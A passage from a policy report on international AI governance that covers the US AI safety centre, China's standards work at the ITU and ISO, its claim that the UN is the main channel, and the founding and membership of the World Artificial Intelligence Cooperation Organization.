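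ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent director, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could soften its findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring it more attention and money. However, the centre still releases some work. In December NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance for uplift studies, one of the subjects missing from the network's document.

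These changes affect what the United States can contribute to the network. The NSA has close intelligence partnerships with Britain, Canada and Australia and could share classified results with them, but it is unlikely to do so with every member. If the most important measurements of American models become secret, the network will have only general methods and tests of older or open models. Those would still help new evaluators, but they would not have helped the governments that wanted to know why they had lost access to Fable 5.

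### China's work through the ITU

China is outside the network but also works on common test methods. At the ITU's 2026 summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The initiative gives CAICT a reason to organise other countries' evaluators, though it is neither a standard nor binding.

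The ITU already had standards on the subject. Its *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (March 2025) sets requirements for benchmarks, meant to make comparisons between models fair and consistent. In December the ITU added a more general standard under the same title. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, it covers, in order, analysing what the test needs, preparing data and equipment, running the test, analysing the results and possibly publishing them. The network's guidance follows much the same sequence.

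Test methods therefore come closer to a real choice of venue than most subjects the two powers dispute. The United States belongs to both the network and the ITU, and it has put forward its own draft in the network, where it has reason to expect a better result. China is not a member of the network, and the countries that are accepted an American text as their starting point. The ITU's standards director, Seizo Onoe, explains in a foreword to the ITU (2025) summit report that consensus decides every step there. China could therefore withhold its agreement. NIST's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence supports this explanation of the American choice.

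Expertise may be another reason the United States favours the network. Its institutes employ people to test advanced models, and some can examine models before release, so an American official might prefer to work on test methods with them even without any rivalry with China. Rivalry and expertise probably both matter, but their effects are hard to separate because both would lead the United States to the same venue.

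The American government let China take the more prominent role at the 2026 AI for Good summit. Semafor reports that China sent a very large delegation, while senior Trump administration officials and the leaders of American frontier laboratories did not attend, although Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. On 9 July the ITU (2026) announced a new group to develop frameworks for trust in AI agents and for their digital identity. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two countries might adopt different standards for agents. A company might then have to build its agents to one set of rules for American customers and another for Chinese ones.

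### ISO, IEC and frontier risk

American and Chinese experts also write AI standards together in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC that first met in Beijing in 2018. Each country has one member, its national standards body. The American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private organisation that runs the subcommittee's secretariat, while China's member is a government agency. Engineers and other specialists do much of the drafting, and the national members vote on the result.

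The United States and China also both belong to the ITU, another technical venue, but SC 42 is probably less politicised. The AI Action Plan names the ITU, but not ISO or the IEC, in its complaint about international bodies, and an American organisation runs SC 42's daily business. The ITU, ISO and the IEC also work together on AI standards. They planned a joint summit on the subject in Seoul for December 2025, according to the ITU (2025). ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) describes a shared database of their AI standards and those of several other bodies.

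SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for its systems, assesses their risks and keeps records, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. American and Chinese companies can both seek certification. But the standard does not specify which abilities are too dangerous to release, so a company with good records could still build a model that helps someone make a weapon.

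ISO standards are also slow to write, usually taking about three years. At the pace the UN Panel reported, agents' capacity for software tasks would double five to nine times before a standard on testing them appeared. A benchmark that was difficult at the start would probably be useless by the end. Definitions, record-keeping and rules for reporting results go out of date more slowly, so they suit ISO and the IEC better than the tests themselves do.

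Some of the most important material cannot go into a public standard. The American threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold details of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A published set of questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker, and a developer could train a model to pass it.

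Experts from the two countries can still work together on sensitive testing questions. In December 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS published a paper on practices for testing military AI (CNAS 2024). The paper came out of almost two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese and other specialists, including former officials. They wrote about testing methods, which did not require them to reveal what any country's weapons can do.

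For frontier risk, a common format for incident reports may be the most useful thing ISO and the IEC could add. Participants in the July discussion warned that if jurisdictions use different methods for reporting incidents, nobody will be able to compare the incidents properly. An agreed format could cover what happened, which safeguards failed and how severe the harm was, while leaving out confidential details about the model. Engineers from both countries could write it in SC 42, but their governments would still have to decide whether to exchange reports.

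## China's claim that the United Nations is the main channel

In its 2025 plan for AI governance, the Chinese government supported a role for the ITU, ISO and IEC in setting technical standards. Chinese diplomats call the United Nations the "main channel" for AI governance as a whole. They seem to promise that China will take the largest questions about AI to a body where every state has a seat, but China's policy texts do not define "main channel".

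### From the 2023 initiative to the September 2026 statement

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, which China hosts for partners in its overseas infrastructure programme. China's Permanent Mission to the UN then sent the text to the Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

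The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, but does not use the words "main channel". It also does not describe the institution's powers. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, take this lack of detail as a sign that China was not ready to move quickly towards oversight bodies or binding treaties.

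By May 2024 China wanted the UN to have a "central role", mainly in helping poorer countries build AI capacity. *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024) reports this wording from a draft of the resolution that the General Assembly adopted that July.

The resolution led to the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Such a group is an informal set of UN delegations with a common interest, and it cannot make decisions for anyone else. China and Zambia co-chaired its first meeting on 3 December 2024. More than 80 other countries sent representatives, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*.

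The group's activities have been modest. Fu (2026) told its members in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that by May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives. Another workshop was planned with the UN's economic and social affairs department for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

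China first used "main channel" in one of these major texts in July 2025, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The phrase appears in the eleventh of the plan's thirteen points, which is about digital governance in general. In the same point, China supported the "establishment and early operation" of the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue.

Two months later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu applied the phrase directly to AI when the UN launched the Dialogue in New York. In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised him as calling for equal participation, "equal decision-making" and equal benefits for all countries. On 31 July 2026 Fu went slightly further, calling the UN "the main channel and the main platform", according to China Daily (2026).

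On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whether the US–China AI dialogue marked a shift in China's stance, since two-country talks were closer to the American approach. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing "at the same time" to talk to the United States. He called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway".

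### What the phrase commits China to

Guo's answer makes clear that calling the UN the main channel does not rule out others. At a minimum, China has committed to supporting the two new UN bodies and taking part in them. It has done so by voting for the Panel's members and sending speakers to both the launch of the Dialogue and its first session. In August 2026 its Foreign Ministry also co-hosted a meeting with the UN on AI and human development in Xi'an, as described in People's Daily Online's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026).

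The 2025 plan assigned much of the remaining work to others or did not assign it at all. It named three standards bodies, of which only the ITU belongs to the UN system. The plan also asked leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories and platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. It proposed testing AI for risks, sharing information about threats and developing emergency responses. These measures would all be useful against frontier risk, but the plan did not assign them to the UN or any other venue.

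China has also founded WAICO, which Fu presents as a complement to the UN's work. China can therefore call the UN the main channel while also negotiating with Washington, writing standards at ISO and running WAICO in Shanghai.

The texts also do not commit China to accepting a UN decision that it dislikes, so China could keep its promise in full without changing any Chinese law. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, Chinese ambassadors have described the UN's immediate role as hosting inclusive first discussions, and have wanted any UN regulation to be flexible enough for countries to write their own rules.

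### What China gains at the UN

Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where China often negotiates alongside the Group of 77. The group has more than 130 members, according to Lynch, so it would have a majority on its own if its members voted together. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China and recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly.

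The UN also suits the way China talks about sovereignty. China's 2024 draft resolution applied "sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" to AI. China had said in its 2023 initiative that suppliers of AI products must obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Such a rule would let a small country refuse a harmful foreign product, and it would also protect China's censorship laws.

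In Geneva in July 2026, ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He probably meant American pressure on countries not to buy from China. Chinese texts also repeatedly oppose "unilateral coercive measures", which in practice include sanctions and export controls. The United States, together with Japan and the Netherlands, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

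Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that outsiders often overlook China's fear that American-led groups of like-minded governments will isolate it. This fear motivates its diplomacy, as does its wish to influence the rules. A forum from which nobody can exclude China offers it some protection, even if the forum decides very little.

China's choice among standards bodies looks more like forum shopping than its absence from the G7 does, because China cannot join the G7. It has successfully proposed AI standards at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, but according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek it seems to prefer the ITU. Governments have a more central role there, while companies and technical experts have more influence in other standards bodies. China can do similar work at the IEEE and the ITU, and appears to favour the one whose procedures suit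 it. It pays the ITU about $6.6 million a year, and its delegates have pressed the organisation to extend its work to fields such as AI.

### The consultation before Geneva

China's emphasis on development is popular with other governments. From January 2026 the UN consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society about the agenda for the Dialogue. It received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building above safety, which most other groups ranked first. Tanner and colleagues add that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

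One question in the questionnaire, reproduced in the OECD's response (2026), asked respondents to choose at most four priorities "for urgent action" from the themes in the Assembly's resolution. A government that chose capacity-building could therefore choose safety as well. If the rankings came from this question, they show which subjects governments chose most often, but not how many governments would give up safety work to get more training or computing power.

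The results do not simply divide rich countries from poor ones either. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more of them than any other group. Many of those who put safety first therefore probably live in countries whose governments put capacity-building first.

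Who takes part in decisions affects what a UN body would do with more power. If only governments decide, as in the General Assembly, capacity-building is likely to be the main priority. If companies, researchers and civil society have more influence, safety will probably get more attention. In 2024 the Biden administration argued for this wider participation, partly to protect technology companies' intellectual property. Ma, by contrast, called for equal decision-making among countries.

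The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting shows the governments' main concern. The co-chairs named four areas of emerging agreement, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and one was that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who can develop and govern AI.

China has also tried to steer the UN Panel towards capacity-building. After the February 2026 vote, its delegate urged the experts to treat it as a "core issue", according to the United Nations meeting record. China also wanted the Panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The experts have limited time, so more work on training and infrastructure could mean less on dangerous capabilities.

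The Panel's first report does not support that worry. The experts found that the AI divide comes partly from unequal power to influence the technology's development, not just from unequal access to it, which is close to what China and the Group of 77 argue, but they also covered security and reliability. Several participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the report had extended the UN's work beyond capacity-building into safety.

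Capacity-building can reduce frontier risk if it teaches skills such as model evaluation and cybersecurity. A government without trained evaluators cannot check a developer's claim that a model is safe, and one without a cybersecurity team can do little in response to a warning. Computing power and language data, which many developing countries want most, would do less to reduce this risk.

### Fairness, state control and the aims of developing countries

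Chinese officials say they prefer the UN because it is fairer. They argue that AI will affect every country, so a few countries should not write the rules on their own. In May 2026 Fu said that AI should not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Secretary-General Guterres made a similar point in Geneva, saying that the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

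This argument is sound whatever China's motives are. At Fu's briefing in July, a Zambian diplomat said a lack of computing power was the main constraint for most African countries. Pakistan's ambassador said developing countries needed the data, models and tools to build AI themselves, as well as access to finished products. But China is one of the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power, so it is not a typical outsider. Its proposals against sanctions would also help Chinese companies buy chips.

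In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that China supports the UN because it "increasingly believes it can control" the organisation. In his view, China uses AI governance at home to entrench state control. For years it spread its influence abroad mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition. Basu says it now also wants international rules that legitimise its approach. He compares this to the way the United States once built an internet regime that reflected its own values and helped its own companies.

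The negotiating papers that Lynch reviewed support Basu's account of China's aims. During the 2024 talks on the Global Digital Compact, China proposed that states eliminate online "misbehaviors", including information that endangers national security. It also wanted states to promise not to interfere in one another's affairs "under the excuse of protecting online human rights".

The evidence that China can control the UN is much weaker. Rwanda and Sweden, which ran the talks, left many of China's amendments out of their next draft. The majority that appointed the Panel included American allies, so it was not a Chinese bloc. Basu also credits the Group of Friends with introducing the July 2024 resolution, although China and Zambia did not launch the group until December.

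Basu accepts that developing countries have not adopted China's programme as a whole. WAICO's founders signed its agreement two months after his essay appeared. This suggests more support than he had found, but most of the Group of 77 did not sign.

Many developing countries may be using the UN, and China's support for them there, for their own purposes. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that governments of formerly colonized countries tend to guard their independence, and that many rely on both Chinese hardware and American software. Zambia, for example, co-chairs the Group of Friends with China, but Whitehead (2026), in *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*, reports that it set conditions when the two countries discussed closer cooperation that August. Governments can also use a right to choose AI products freely to reject Chinese suppliers.

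This explanation fits China's mixed results best. Its resolution on capacity-building won wide support because it offered other states something they wanted, while its proposals on state security and human rights made much less progress. China may well have the aims Basu describes, but at the UN it has succeeded mainly where other governments already shared its position.

### Where UN action would bind China

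Supporting the UN requires little of China when the subject is training officials in other countries. Support is harder on military AI, human rights and the most capable models, because effective UN action would restrict what China itself does.

China was among the first countries to call at the UN for responsible use of AI weapons, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek. It has contributed regularly to the UN's expert talks on autonomous weapons and submitted a position paper on military AI in December 2021. Its ambassadors have accused the United States, without always naming it, of seeking "absolute military superiority".

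These statements ask for restraint in general terms. In the 2023 initiative, China called on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI, but it proposed no limit on any weapon and no way to check compliance, so each government would judge its own prudence. None of the thirteen points in the 2025 plan deals with military AI, and the Panel and the Dialogue, which China supports, are limited to civilian uses. A vote for specific restrictions on weapons that China is developing would be much stronger evidence than these statements.

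China has opposed even an advisory role for the UN on human rights and technology. The draft Global Digital Compact called for Guterres to plan a UN advisory service that would give states "practical guidance on human rights and technology issues". The service would have had no power to inspect or punish anyone. Lynch reports that China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria proposed deleting the passage. Japan, which doubted the need for new AI institutions, also wanted it removed, so China's proposal alone does not prove hostility to human rights. But China also suggested calling economic development the "primary and basic human right", and its own draft resolution on AI did not mention human rights.

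China is more willing to discuss rights when it can choose the subject. In 2023 and 2024 it initiated three joint statements at the UN Human Rights Council, on protecting women, children and people with disabilities from harm by AI. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that China took the initiative in a body where it often faces criticism. The statements also stressed respect for each country's sovereignty, laws and "national conditions", which would give a government grounds to reject outside criticism of its surveillance or censorship.

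The United States and China are therefore closer on binding UN rules than their speeches suggest. The United States openly rejects such rules, and China, though it supports the UN as a place for discussion, has shown little sign of wanting UN supervision itself.

China has also repeated this position when asked about frontier risk. On 15 September 2026, after some American technology leaders had called for slower AI development, a reporter asked Guo how China assessed the danger. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He pointed to a new version of China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. He repeated that the UN was the main channel,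 but did not propose anything for it to do about the most capable models.

A week later, Guterres proposed sharing safety information. To take part fully, China would have to tell other governments about dangerous abilities or serious failures in Chinese models, including some that its companies might prefer to keep secret.

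## China's new organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, the Chinese government published the plan in which it called the UN the main channel. The same day, it proposed a new AI organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly meeting in Shanghai.

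### From a speech to a treaty

Li's proposal settled little apart from the organisation's name, purpose and host city. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

President Xi raised the idea at the APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026 Chinese officials said at a press conference in Beijing that they were speeding up the preparations. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as a response to developing countries' requests for help in closing the digital divide.

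Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN Dialogue ended its first session in Geneva. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended. The official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but mentions no formal link between the two bodies. WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

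These aims are broad enough for almost any government to accept. The RCC, a regional organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, gives a more practical list. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. The objectives it lists also include widening access to AI and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

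Neither summary covers WAICO's governing bodies, voting rules or budget, or how it will admit later members. These provisions will largely determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote, the other founders could outvote China, as states sometimes outvote the United States at the UN. But China could get the decisions it wants even without special voting rights if it pays most of the budget and supplies most of the staff.

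Signing a treaty usually shows only that a country intends to join, and its government must then approve the treaty under its own law. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the text of the decision published in Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it, according to Xinhua.

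Russia followed within two weeks. The Russian news site Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a resolution accepting the agreement, and that the Russian foreign ministry had been instructed to notify the Chinese government. This instruction suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined. The UN Secretary-General does this job for many treaties with wide membership.

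WAICO was not yet running in November. Guo still spoke of preparing the organisation and said that China would push to get it operating.

### Who has signed

Guo said there were 38 founding members. In its account of the July ceremony, the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 29 countries but named only six, including China. Other accounts include more names.

| When they signed | Countries | Who names them |
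|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 16 July 2026 | Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | RCC |
| 16 July 2026 | Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, Venezuela | Press reports |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam | Fudan University |

The press reports in the third row are The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relies on Reuters, and an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), which names Brazil and Serbia but not the other two. For the last row, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms five of the eight signatures. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu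 Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds those of Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

The sources' membership totals do not match. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists six named states, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones as the July founders, 28 in all. China may be the 29th, since the Russian trade publication Sostav (2026) describes the founders as Russia, China and 27 others. Adding the eight late signatories then gives 37, one fewer than Guo's 38. Either another state signed after July, or the ministry's original 29 did not include China.

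The table therefore identifies 22 of the 38 founders. None of the 22 belongs to the G7, the OECD or the safety institute network. Most of the other 16 are probably African.

### An empty place among the institutions

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to work out what kind of organisation China was proposing by comparing its stated design with fourteen other AI institutions and texts. They recorded who could join each one and gave it up to five points for organisational machinery: a published charter, permanent staff, a budget, rules for making decisions and a clear list of members. They also scored how strongly each founding text stressed certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Guey and colleagues combined five of these scores into one number:

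orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score places a body on the side of sovereignty and development, and a negative score places it on the side of rights and safety. A separate breadth score runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The table gives eight of the fifteen results. BRICS is a group of emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

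| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and UN Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Safety institute network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
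| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

WAICO and China's 2023 initiative are the only two of the fifteen that combine full openness with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration, so the study concludes that no organisation held this position before WAICO. It also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made development central to its agenda, and six scored zero for it. Whatever China's motives, developing countries had reason to feel that the best-organised AI bodies focused mainly on other issues.

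The finding depends heavily on where the study draws the boundary. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that fully stressed all five would score +1, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to all, scores exactly +1. The study groups it with the UN bodies near the centre, but it is closer to China's initiative than to the UN Dialogue. A change of half a point on a single principle could move it level with China's initiative, which would then no longer be alone in the corner.

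Two careful readers might easily differ by half a point. The study did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores, but it lists this as a next step. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is a reason to check the scores, and anyone can do so using the data they released. The study is not simply promotional, since it rated WAICO joint lowest for machinery and described who would pay and who would decide as unresolved.

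WAICO's score of +2.0 is based on a founding statement, while the scores of several of its competitors are based on negotiated legal texts. Governments can promise openness, equality and development in a speech without deciding whose development comes first, but they have to decide once they negotiate a budget or a voting rule. WAICO's score therefore measures how China described the organisation in 2025.

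The study leaves out the ITU, which is open to all states and works on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues respond that the ITU is a technical agency that would score near the centre, and that their claim concerns general-purpose AI organisations. This distinction was fair in June but has become less convincing since the signing, because two of the three functions that the RCC lists, standards and interoperability, are technical work that the ITU already does.

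### What the founding membership shows

The study makes three predictions about WAICO, which its founding membership can now test.

The first prediction is that most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. They are, but this was not hard to predict, because reports about which regions China was inviting had already appeared. The paper states that it used those reports to form expectations instead of coding them.

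Guey and colleagues also expected that WAICO would set no political condition for entry. The official summary mentions none beyond the purposes of the UN Charter, which every UN member has already accepted. The founders include Iran's Islamic republic, communist one-party states such as Cuba and Laos, and large democracies such as Brazil and Indonesia. Russia and Georgia, which fought a war in 2008, both signed. But China invited the founders, so their membership is weaker evidence of openness than admitting a government that China dislikes would be. The study's phrase "any sovereign state" also implies a political condition for Taiwan, which China does not regard as a state.

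The third prediction is that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the group that democracies founded in 2020. This holds so far, since only two of the 22 known founders, Brazil and Serbia, had joined the partnership before they signed in Shanghai, though the unnamed founders could add to the overlap. The authors' explanation that a small overlap would reflect "self-selection by states on opposite sides of the field" is less well supported, because Brazil and Serbia evidently did not think they had to choose between the two groups.

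The three predictions are about who would join WAICO, and give little indication of what its members would do together. All three could come true whether WAICO rivalled Western bodies, helped the UN or did something else.

### Rival, complement or caucus

WAICO looks most like a rival to Western bodies in its membership. Guey and colleagues argue that it competes by dropping the test of shared values that keeps many states out of the older clubs, and they call this competitive regime creation. But WAICO does not meet Morse and Keohane's criteria for that term. Most of the known founders did not belong to the Western clubs, so they could not shift their efforts from those clubs to a challenger. WAICO had also not started work in November, so it had no rules that could conflict with older ones.

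WAICO could challenge older bodies such as ISO and the ITU by setting its own technical standards. If it adopted a standard for AI agents that differed from an ISO or ITU standard, and its members wrote WAICO's version into their laws, companies selling in those countries would have to follow it. If WAICO instead helped its members apply ISO and ITU standards, it would strengthen those bodies.

Chinese officials prefer to describe WAICO as a complement to the UN. Its agreement refers to the UN Charter, and Guterres came to the signing. Both organisations are also concerned with capacity-building, which can lead to competition as well as cooperation. A small government with two or three officials working on AI may have to choose between a workshop in Shanghai and a UN meeting in New York. Guey and colleagues add that WAICO puts sovereignty and development first, while the UN also insists on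 human rights, so the two could compete for the loyalty of developing countries.

They favour the reading that WAICO will coordinate developing countries, which would agree on a position in Shanghai and then take it to larger forums. They call WAICO "a caucus with an address". China already works with larger groups of this kind, the Group of 77 and the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. WAICO's 38 founders hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, so they would need other countries' support to win a contested vote.

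WAICO could still be useful as a caucus if it had permanent staff who drafted common positions between UN meetings. It also includes Russia, which is not in the Group of 77. The next session of the UN Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be the first good chance to see whether WAICO's members submit joint proposals. If they speak and vote much as they did before, that will be evidence against the view that WAICO works as a caucus.

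In November Guo said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which would make it more like a development agency. This and the RCC's list of functions suggest that WAICO would train officials, help countries adopt AI and promote open-source tools. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so WAICO could also help Chinese companies find users abroad, much as the American export programme is meant to help American companies. Users would benefit too, provided that WAICO let them choose among suppliers.

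Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more dismissive, and thought WAICO was largely about optics. They had good reason to think so that month, when China had a ceremony and a list of signatures but no public budget or programme. The ratifications since then count somewhat against this view, because a government that only wanted publicity could have stopped at the ceremony. They do not refute it, since ratification requires little of China and many international organisations exist legally without doing much. A published budget, with contributions from members other than China, would be better evidence that the founders take WAICO seriously.

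On any of these readings, frontier risk is a small part of WAICO's remit. "Safe" is one of several adjectives in its stated aims, and the RCC's list of functions does not include testing advanced models or reporting incidents. China is the only known founder whose companies build models near the frontier. An agreement among WAICO's members could help them use such models more safely, but it would not cover the American companies that build the most capable ones.

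### Kazakhstan in both camps

Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as the anchor of a "second pole" in AI governance. But a country can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, and Kazakhstan joined the two within about three weeks. It became a signatory of Pax Silica at the summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, and on 16 July its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

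Neither the Pax Silica declaration nor the official summary of WAICO forbids a country from belonging to both. The two groups also do different jobs, so joining both is not forum shopping. Kazakhstan can offer minerals and seek investment through Pax Silica, while WAICO promises training, common standards and easier access to AI. Kazakhstan also borders China and Russia, and would have found it awkward to stay out of WAICO when both were founding it.

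Kazakhstan could remain in both WAICO and Pax Silica indefinitely unless one group began to demand its loyalty. The Pax Silica signatories have said they will protect sensitive technology, and the United States wants its partners to copy American export controls. If Washington asked Kazakhstan to stop advanced chips from reaching China or Russia, that would mean acting against two fellow members of WAICO. American officials deciding who may use a restricted American model might also question whether a WAICO member counts as a "trusted partner".

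The case counts against the claim that governments are sorting themselves into two camps. So does Brazil's attendance as a guest at the G7 summit in Évian in June, a month before it signed in Shanghai. Neither disproves the study's weaker idea of two poles, because in the study a pole is a set of aims around which countries can gather, and a country may be drawn to both.

Two or three countries have ties to both sides, which is too few to judge how common such ties are, especially while 16 of WAICO's founders remain unnamed. None of America's core allies has joined WAICO, and neither China nor Russia has joined Pax Silica. The countries with ties to both sides supply raw materials or want technology, and they have the most to gain from dealing with both powers.

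### A new organisation and the main channel

Founding WAICO does not directly contradict China's claim that the UN is the main channel for AI governance, because China has never promised to deal with AI only at the UN. In its November statements on ratification, China also did not propose moving any UN work to Shanghai.

The two policies still conflict somewhat. China could have offered the same training and technology through the ITU, where it already has influence, or through a new UN programme. Creating a separate organisation gave it the headquarters and the chance to shape the founding agreement, and left the United States without a vote. These advantages go to the host and have little to do with giving all countries an equal say. Speed and cost may also have mattered, because a UN programme would have needed money from an organisation that is short of it.

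The state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) welcomed China's ratification, complaining that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have too little representation in it. WAICO may improve their representation, but it adds to the fragmentation, at least for now. It will reduce fragmentation only if governments start to use it in place of several other institutions, and the most obvious candidates for replacement include the UN's own programmes.

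Once WAICO is running, China will also be able to choose whether to take a proposal on training or technical standards to 193 states at the UN or to a few dozen in Shanghai. If it went to Shanghai after failing to win support at the UN, that would be forum shopping, and its claim that the UN is the main channel would lose much of its meaning.

China's financial contributions may give an earlier sign of how much importance it attaches to WAICO, the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, since it can afford to support all three. The Panel and the Dialogue depend on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions, while WAICO will need a building, a secretariat and a programme.

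## Why China is outside the safety institute network and the OECD

China decided whom to invite to WAICO, but other governments control entry to the safety institute network and the OECD, and China belongs to neither. A government may be outside such a body because the members did not invite it, it preferred to stay out, or it had no agency that could take part. Only preferring to stay out can count as forum shopping. The reasons can reinforce one another, since a government that expects a refusal has little incentive to set up the agency it would need.

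### How the network chose its members

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Her department and the State Department hosted its first meeting that November (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). The hosts followed the list of Seoul signatories only loosely. Elmgren and Guest point out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Kenya received an invitation without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but took part only through the EU.

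A country also did not need a safety institute to join the network. Kenya and Australia had none in November 2024, and the mission statement published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada allowed for them by including "government mandated offices". Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible and was more a gathering than an organisation.

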